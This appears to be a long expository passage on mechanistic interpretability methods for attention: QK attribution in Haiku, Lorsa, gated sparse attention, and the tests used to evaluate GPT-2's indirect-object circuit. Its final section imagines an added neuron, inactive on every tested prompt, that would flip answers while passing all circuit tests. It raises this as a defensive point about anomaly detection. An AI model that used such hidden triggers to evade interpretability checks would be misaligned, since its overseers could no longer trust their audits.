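1. Replace the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features can carry information between positions.
2. Keep the transcoders for the MLPs, and add features from sparse autoencoders trained on the output of every attention layer.
3. Drop the transcoders, train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, and connect only features in neighbouring layers.

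With each of these, an edge can pass through several heads in the same layer but never through a chain of heads. The first two let errors build up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs, so Kamath and colleagues chose the third.

With this choice, Kamath and colleagues explain more about attention but less about MLPs. Between neighbouring layers, information can pass through attention, through the MLP or along the residual stream. A transcoder made the MLP route linear, but with the original MLP restored, the graph contains only the MLP's slope on the prompt under study. For a neuron that computes max(0, x − 2), the slope at x = 1 is zero, so the graph would show no influence through this neuron, although raising x to 3 would switch it on. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions through MLPs may be hard to interpret or may hold only for one prompt.

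### What the heads match

The answer "Sally" depends on two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the word before it, "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", in the key. These heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates features that represent "the last token was Aunt".

At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". Their attention scores combine two heuristics, one that favours any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles. The model can therefore find the right token partly by its meaning. In the toy models of 2021, induction heads found the right token by matching the current token with a record, kept at each earlier position, of the token before it.

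Both kinds of match occur when Haiku completes the longer prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a feature for "token after Mary" in the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little, so the two matches are separate reasons for attending to the same token. The constant part of the query also interacts with general name features, so the heads have some tendency to attend to names whatever the current token is.

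To test the account of "Sally", Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the total. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the "Sally" token in these heads, but only in the keys. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Because the information available for copying stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the features direct the attention.

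Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Explaining one head's attention on the intact prompt therefore doesn't explain how other heads would replace it.

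For the multiple-choice question, they had expected the model to mark "1945" as the correct answer and attend to it because of this mark. The QK attributions support this, since the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features in the key. Part of the score comes from the constant in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice between options.

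The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B, in some trials also adding them to option A or C. The model's answer shifted in response, which they regard as confirming the mechanism.

But this mostly raises the further question of how the model identifies 1945 as correct. In the graph, the "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

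### Checking a statement without working out the answer

The most surprising case is the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku outputs "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the expected mechanism, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from general noun features and some banana features. The inputs differ slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers.

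The difference lies in which heads carry the information. One group, the *concordance heads*, connects "banana" to the "plausible properties" feature in the yellow case. Another group, the *discordance heads*, connects it to the "discordant statements" feature in the red case. Both groups read the colour in their queries and "banana" in their keys, but they respond in opposite ways:

| Pair of features | Effect on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score |
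|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

The comparison thus happens in the attention scores. A graph with frozen attention patterns can show that information from "banana" led to "Yes" or "No", but the step that decides between them is in the patterns the researchers froze.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by reducing one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" at moderate intervention strengths. Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also reverse the answer.

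Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change in the concordance heads than turning "Yes" into "No" took in the discordance heads. One possible reason is that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it, just as people can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. This explanation is speculative because nobody has established which aspects the individual heads check.

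The same heads also help with arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", a feature for numbers five apart is active, and it interacts with the "5" or "6" in the sum. With "5", the interaction raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and with "6" it does the reverse. Here too the researchers found no clear sign that the model first computes 23 or 24 and then compares. If it doesn't, checking an answer may depend on different mechanisms from producing one. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. They don't know how many kinds of property these heads can check, or exactly what information the heads' OV circuits use to signal whether an answer is correct.

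### Competition, position and error

QK attributions explain a head's attention scores but not how those scores compete in the softmax, which ACC++ does explain. Kamath and colleagues can compute both positive and negative attributions at every position, so they have information about the competing tokens. But they have to search by hand for the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

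Their account of "Sally" also leaves out the effect of position. If a story mentioned Aunt Sally and then Aunt Ruth, both names would match the "aunt or uncle" features, and a head would need something else to favour the more recent one. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change how queries and keys combine depending on where the tokens are. Part of the attention score then comes from the tokens' positions and doesn't appear as a feature in the residual stream. The researchers say their method can be extended to such models, but they left the role of position in this example for later work.

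Anything the features fail to reconstruct enters the scores as error terms. The published cases all use short prompts, and the names of the heads describe only what they do on those prompts. Kamath and colleagues expect the same heads to have other functions in other contexts.

### Replacing heads with smaller units

Another approach replaces the attention heads, as transcoders replace MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, start from the idea that a head may do several unrelated jobs and may share a job with other heads. They train a substitute for each attention layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). It has far more heads than the original layer, but only a few contribute at each token.

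Each Lorsa head reads a single number from every position, takes the average weighted by its attention pattern, and writes the result along one direction:

z_i = Σ_j A(i, j) (w_V · x_j)

output at position i = z_i × w_O

An original head in Pythia-160M writes along 64 directions, so its output can contain many kinds of information. A Lorsa head's output is the single number z_i, and the terms of the sum show which earlier tokens it came from. He and colleagues trained Lorsa on two models:

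| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Distinct QK circuits in Lorsa per layer | 96 | 256 |

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to functions that the model spreads over several of its original heads. For example, one Lorsa head in Pythia is an induction head specifically for the word "you", and two original heads share this function almost equally. Either original head's attention pattern would be misleading on its own, because it also serves that head's other functions.

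Some Lorsa heads in Llama have narrow roles in arithmetic. In "36+62=", three of them together identify the first number. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

An automated test measured how well short descriptions fit Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features. Lorsa heads did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15, so they are about as easy to describe as the features.

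Lorsa explains what heads write in more detail than where they attend. In Pythia, groups of 64 Lorsa heads share query and key matrices, so the 6,000 heads in a layer have only 96 attention patterns, eight times as many as the original attention layer. He and colleagues tried to give the heads smaller QK circuits, but performance dropped. Most heads in their Lorsa layers were inactive, and an early search found no Lorsa heads that work together the way previous-token and induction heads do, with one head's output shaping another's attention. In the 2026 conference version, He and colleagues add that they replaced all the parts of a toy transformer with sparse ones and found clean circuits in it.

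Lorsa's attention patterns are also newly trained. He and colleagues found that its QK circuits don't simply copy the original ones. An explanation of why a Lorsa head attends to a token is therefore about the substitute, and researchers need to intervene on the original model to show that the explanation applies there.

### Graphs with sparse attention and sparse MLPs

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed Lorsa and combined it with transcoders to build what the team calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool that draws graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The example graph is for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it now has nodes for attention as well as for MLPs.

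Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the features that contribute most to each Lorsa node's attention, both individually and in pairs of one query feature and one key feature. A single graph can therefore contain both the features that an attention node copies and the features that direct its attention. The method also represents the MLPs with transcoders, so it avoids the original MLP's nonlinearity, which Kamath and colleagues had to reintroduce.

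The design resembles the first two options that Kamath and colleagues rejected because errors built up over the layers. The main open question is whether Lorsa avoids this buildup, and the announcement includes no error measurements for Qwen3-1.7B.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied transcoders and Lorsa to the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose transformer plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The transformer treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently features responded to one kind of situation. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the original MLP neurons 2.05.

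In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The model gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features at h7, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that receive information from the bishop's square. Cutting their attention from h7 to d3 lowered the checkmating move's probability to 23.4 per cent. Setting the features to the negative of their normal values lowered it to 0.7 per cent, but this intervention is much stronger than removing them.

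Another Lorsa feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. It was inactive at h7, which the black rook doesn't defend. When the researchers copied the feature's activation from a nearby square to h7, the probability of checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. The model's output thus seems to depend on whether the square is defended.

Lin and colleagues argue that the model overestimated the need to defend, which may explain its hesitation. Removing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6 per cent, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7 per cent, although the pawn has no part in the checkmate.

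Unlike attribution graphs, their graphs measure an edge by removing one feature from the original model, letting everything after it respond, and recording how much a later feature changes. Attention patterns can also change, so an edge includes the feature's influence on where heads attend. But the edge combines this with the feature's influence on what the heads copy, and the two can't be separated. The study therefore shows which squares exchange information, but explains less about why the attention between them arises. It covers a single model, and some of the features remained uninterpretable.

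### Training a model to use less attention

Instead of building a substitute, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model so that there is less attention to explain. They continued the training of existing models with a gate on every connection between two tokens. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the probability that it opens depends on the match between query and key:

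P(gate from i to j is open) = σ(q_i · k_j)

weight used = gate × softmax weight

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A closed gate removes a token's influence completely, which softmax alone cannot do because its weights are never exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

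| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target. In GPT-2, a head at a given token now usually attends to nothing. The sequences were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so the results don't show how well the method would preserve performance on long documents.

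The circuits also became smaller. On a prompt where GPT-2 has to copy a sequence of letters, the sparse model needed 9 heads to account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original model. Across tasks that included indirect object identification and greater-than, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

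Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined ten attribution graphs. To account for 90 per cent of an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. Closed gates contribute exactly zero, so the researchers could skip them, which cut the time to compute a graph's contributions from several hours to several minutes. This makes the many possible paths much more manageable, even though the graphs still use transcoders.

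For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the influence from "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original model. The queries of these five heads depended mainly on features for tokens in brackets or quotation marks, and their keys depended mainly on "opposite" and "large" features.

Draye and colleagues say this agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar prompt in French, which asks Haiku for the opposite of "petit" (small). The agreement is only broad. Both models use a limited set of heads whose attention depends on the request for an opposite, but they don't seem to direct that attention in the same way. The "opposite" features act on the key side in the sparse GPT-2 and on the query side in Haiku. Weakening them on the query side made Haiku predict synonyms of "petit"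 instead of "grand" (large).

Findings about the sparse GPT-2 may not hold for the original model, as with the GPT-2 models retrained without layer normalisation. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant, but a retrained model working with very few connections is not evidence that the original's other connections do nothing.

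## What tests of a circuit show when parts of the model stay unexplained

Draye and colleagues had to retrain GPT-2 before it could work with so few connections, whereas the usual faithfulness test does not change the weights. In that test, the indirect object circuit keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference, although Wang and colleagues could not explain the MLPs, layer normalisation or the attention of the S-Inhibition heads. The score can be high because all three kept working while the researchers knocked out the heads outside the circuit.

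The circuit would still score 87 per cent if the researchers had picked the same 26 heads but misdescribed all of them. The score therefore supports their choice of heads, but their account of what each head does needs other evidence.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues knew that a circuit could be faithful and still leave out important heads, so they added two stricter tests. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads from the circuit. The first test removes K from both the circuit and the model:

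incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A circuit is complete if this number is small for every choice of K. The earlier toy model shows what the test adds. Its logit difference is 3 × max(A, B) + C, where C is a component, not the circuit. Mean ablation sets A and B to 0 and C to 1.

| Proposed circuit | Removed from both | Circuit's score | Model's score | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
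| A | nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit with A alone is perfectly faithful, but it fails as soon as A is gone, because the model still has B.

The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit form about 67 million possible sets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues therefore tested ten random sets, each class of heads, and ten sets from a greedy search, which adds heads one at a time to maximise incompleteness. Incompleteness was small for the random sets and the classes, but reached 3.09 for the greedy sets. That is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference, which measures its preference for the right name. The match with the circuit's faithfulness score is a coincidence. Most of the greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the heads had in common.

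The second test, minimality, looks for heads that don't belong. For every head v in the circuit there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K is necessary because of redundancy. In the toy circuit with A and B, removing A matters only after B has been removed, when it lowers the score from 4 to 1. Every head in the indirect object circuit passed with a score of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold of only about 0.04.

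Arora and colleagues use the word "completeness" for a simpler test. They remove the whole circuit from the model, so K in the notation above is the entire circuit, and check that this does as much damage as removing everything. This takes one experiment instead of millions, but it can miss mismatches that appear when only some of the circuit's heads are removed, like those the greedy search found.

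GPT-2's MLPs, like the max operation in the toy model, run on both sides of every comparison, so none of these tests can show what the MLPs do.

### One circuit, many scores

The faithfulness score also changes with seemingly minor details of the test. Miller and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit in several ways and got scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Knocking out connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The score was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which keeps only the listed connections at the listed positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, so it also fails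 to match the model.

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 500, gives 288 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too.

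An average can also hide large errors on single prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, which fits the later finding from ACC++ that GPT-2 handles the two name orders differently. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched inputs from the original task for the worst cases and found some where the circuit's output was very different from the model's. Some failures had a pattern, such as romantic contexts, while others looked random.

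No neutral test can determine the right score for a circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained, and which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes it, so the connection seems essential. Both results are right, because resample ablation tests whether the model needs the information that varies between inputs, while zero ablation tests whether it needs anything the connection carries. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 decides to output a name at all should use zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

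### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a stricter method called causal scrubbing. Researchers hypothesise which paths through the model matter, then replace the activations on every other path with those from a different prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

Suppose head A feeds head B, both write to the output, and the hypothesis includes only the path from A through B. An ordinary knockout test leaves head A intact, so A's direct contribution also reaches the output. Causal scrubbing computes A twice: on the original prompt for the path through B, and on a different prompt for the direct path. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider the full method impractical in many cases.

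One of the researchers who found the indirect object circuit later tested it this way on 100 prompts. He replaced the activations on paths outside the hypothesis with activations from sentences that had the same template but random names. In the first experiment, the heads could influence each other only as the circuit diagram shows, but information could pass through any MLP on the way. In the second, the heads inside the circuit had to influence each other directly. The second experiment was less strict at the start of the circuit, where it allowed any path from the tokens to inputs that the original account had not specified, such as the S-Inhibition heads' queries.

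| MLPs between the circuit's heads | Logit difference that remained | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 50% | 57 points |
| Excluded | 22% | 64 points |

The researcher was unsure how to interpret these numbers. Their best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 does the task, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a concise way to describe them. The results left the researcher with a lower opinion of the explanation than the 87 per cent figure had suggested, but without serious doubts about the paper's claims. They attributed the gap to resample ablation doing more damage here than mean ablation, and to the original test letting the Name Movers receive the Induction heads' output directly, a connection the circuit diagram doesn't include.

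This reading seems fair, though results vary widely between single prompts. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of 57 points leaves an uncertainty of only about 6 points in the average, so the drop from 50 to 22 per cent is probably real. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, the wrong name would score higher on about a fifth of prompts in the first version and on more than a third in the second. The researcher suspected that different names set off different mechanisms.

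The drop from 50 to 22 per cent is also some of the most direct evidence about what the analysis misses by leaving the MLPs unexplained. The second experiment allowed more paths at the start of the circuit but still kept less than half as much as the first, so the signals between heads seem to depend heavily on the MLPs in between.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Another kind of test applies the explanation to sentences it was not built from. The three-step algorithm removes every repeated name, so it leaves no answer when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on such prompts. To test this, they inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and final sentence of a prompt. As a control, they made the extra sentence about "John" instead.

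| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence as the cause, so the prediction was partly right. But the model still chose the right name about three times in four, which the algorithm can't explain. The researchers also concede that somebody could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

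In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such sentences. They added "Mary was happy" after the opening clause about the store, and in a longer version mentioned "Mary" a third time.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Whole model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | not needed |
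| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The circuit did much better than the model on sentences that the circuit's algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the original account, the repetition detectors act only at the second "John", so the researchers keep these heads' output there and knock it out everywhere else by replacing it with an average. The circuit can then detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, which in effect marks "John" as the name to avoid. The original prompts wouldn't expose this problem, because they repeat only one name.

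When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. They had to add ten connections for the second "Mary" and ten more for the third, after which the circuits' logit differences were 77 and 78 per cent of the model's. The list of heads supports their conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The algorithm generalises less well because it has no step for choosing between two repeated names, yet GPT-2 picks the right one about 89 per cent of the time on the prompts with two mentions. Head 2.2, which attends more to whichever name comes first, may be part of how the model chooses. Both the model and the circuit did better when "Mary" came before "John".

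Cao and colleagues found that head 8.6 attends from a preposition to a repeated name, and that rule holds on these prompts. In the full model, the head split its attention roughly equally between the two repeated names. The S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended much more to the second "John", so they must respond to something besides repetition.

What counts as a repetition is also unclear. A 2026 experiment compared 128 matched pairs of prompts, such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" and the same text with "Cedar Park". The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and the share of right answers from 95.4 to 94.5 per cent. The Duplicate Token heads did respond to the repetition, with more than half their attention from the park's "Mary" going to the first "Mary". But the S-Inhibition heads still gave most of their attention to the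 second "John". Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to make the model avoid it. Perhaps the S-Inhibition heads ignore names that don't refer to a person, but the experiment included no interventions, so this is a guess.

### What an attention pattern can show by itself

In the park sentences, a head attended to a repeated name, but this had little effect. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result about how little an attention pattern may reveal in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To determine which closing bracket is allowed next, a model has to find the last bracket that is still open. An easily interpretable head would attend mainly to that bracket.

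Transformers don't have to work this way. Once "(" and ")" have closed each other, the pair should no longer affect predictions. Wen and colleagues considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if, for every matching pair,

s(q, open) − s(q, close) = s(q′, open) − s(q′, close)

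where s is the attention score and q and q′ are any two closing brackets that might be doing the attending. Very different patterns meet this condition. Perfectly even attention does, because both sides are then zero.

A head that attends evenly over the string "[()" averages the values of the three brackets, if we ignore the start marker. If the value of ")" is the exact opposite of the value of "(", the two cancel and leave a third of the value of "[". Layer normalisation restores its length, and an MLP can use the result to determine that "]" may come next. The proof that such solutions exist uses a six-layer MLP after the attention. The attention pattern contains no information about the brackets, because the values, the normalisation and the MLP determine which bracket may come next.

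Wen and colleagues also trained models that reached at least 97 per cent accuracy but typically lacked the interpretable pattern, and the patterns varied widely between models. They proved that pruning a large random transformer can approximate any given transformer, so a single weight matrix may be uninformative as well.

The researchers say their results don't contradict circuit-level work on a particular model. The label "Name Movers", for example, is based on interventions and tests of the heads' weights as well as on their attention patterns. The warning applies more strongly to heads whose role was inferred mainly from where they attend, such as the "fuzzy" ones.

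### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and for each of these they found several consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons. They also searched the network for two different XOR algorithms, and each algorithm got a perfect score on a standard causal test at several locations.

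Chen and colleagues, who found two almost separate circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2, also repeated the search 20 times while penalising overlap. These 20 circuits had 11 connections in common out of the 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Those 11 were still enough for more than 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers reduced them to a chain of just three connections, which chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time with everything else set to zero:

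input → MLP 0 → head 10.7 → output

This result is a reason for caution about calling such a subgraph the model's mechanism. Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. A likely explanation is that "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers "John" further. If so, the chain gets the right answer without any of the steps Wang and colleagues describe. Removing any one of the chain's connections from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, so none of them is essential by itself.

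Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they removed only the first of the two circuits, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though more than nine tenths of the second remained. The second circuit works when everything else is switched off, but evidently not when some 30,000 other connections are left on. Some of the alternatives may therefore be artefacts of switching off most of the model.

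A stricter goal narrows the choice. With one search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6 per cent when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. (Overlap here means shared connections as a share of all connections in either circuit.)

Researchers dispute whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those extracted with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers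 trained small transformers to use two different rules, and could tell the rules apart with the same tests. They also warn against testing whole components, because keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about GPT-2 and the indirect object task after testing whether two competent analysts would tell a regulator the same thing about a model. Of 15,840 combinations of settings from published methods, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. When a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and dominant layers, 73 per cent of pairs gave different statements. Early layers dominated in 48 per cent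 of cases and late layers in 44 per cent.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the settings include different kinds of ablation, which measure different things. Circuit size matters even more. Among circuits of the same size, the statement about layers differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. Mahale also argues that the circuits don't share a mechanism, because their agreement on which prompts they get wrong rarely exceeds chance. But a third of them had only ten connections, and the least accurate groups were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Circuits that don't do the task can't show that it can be done in many ways. The study is better evidence that a single circuit, reported without its settings, is a poor basis for saying where in a model a behaviour happens.

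### How much explanation is enough

How much these results matter depends on what the explanation is for. Yip and colleagues argue that an account without the MLPs may be unusable for the most ambitious purposes, such as detecting anomalies or guaranteeing how a model behaves in the worst case, because unexplained MLPs leave many parameters unconstrained. A stack of k linear layers, each an m × m matrix, is equivalent to one matrix with m² numbers, but describing the stack takes k × m² numbers when there is a nonlinearity between the layers. The indirect object account places almost no limits on the roughly 57 million MLP weights in GPT-2 small.

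Suppose somebody adds one neuron to an MLP in GPT-2. The neuron outputs max(0, x − 10), where x is its input, and strongly promotes the wrong name when active. If x stayed below 10 on every prompt that researchers tried, the neuron would not change the results for faithfulness, completeness or minimality, or for causal scrubbing with the MLPs intact. The description of the 26 heads would be equally true of both models, but the modified model would fail whenever x rose above 10. More interventions on ordinary prompts would not reveal the problem. Only an account that covers the MLP's weights could rule out such a neuron without testing an input that activates it.

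The opposing view, which Méloux and colleagues describe as pragmatic, is that an explanation needs only to predict what a model does or allow people to change it, and doesn't have to be unique or complete. With the duplicated-name prompts, for example, Wang and colleagues predicted a real weakness of GPT-2 while its MLPs, layer normalisation and attention patterns were still unexplained. They could not have done so yet if they had waited for a full account of the MLPs, because such accounts exist only for toy models. Chen and colleagues likewise maintain that circuits are meaningful and causally relevant even though no single one is *the* mechanism.

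In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested models on questions with an intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step alone. With this change, Qwen3-1.7B answered the Eiffel Tower question with "France" instead of "Paris". Across three small models, the answer began with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never had this effect. A researcher can therefore change an answer through a dozen neurons without knowing what the rest of the model does.

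The steering was less clean than it looks from these numbers. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons and found that one to eight were enough to make the model prefer the intermediate step. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets that shared no neurons could each produce it. Activations from an unrelated question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption.

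Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that the model depended on to answer questions about capital cities, but there was no sign that they held any information about the country. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, setting random neurons to zero had no such effect, and the result carried over to new questions. Many researchers would accept this as evidence that the neurons help to recall capitals. But giving the neurons their values from a question about a different country changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question.

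Defenders of the pragmatic view can respond to this result by demanding better controls, such as activations from other questions as well as random neurons. They have no comparable answer to the hidden neuron, because it is inactive on the prompts that researchers use to check predictions and interventions. Someone who wants to detect anomalies might reply that researchers can flag unusual MLP activity without knowing what it means. That could catch a neuron that is normally off, but unusual inputs are not always dangerous, and identifying the dangerous ones would again require some idea of what the MLP does.
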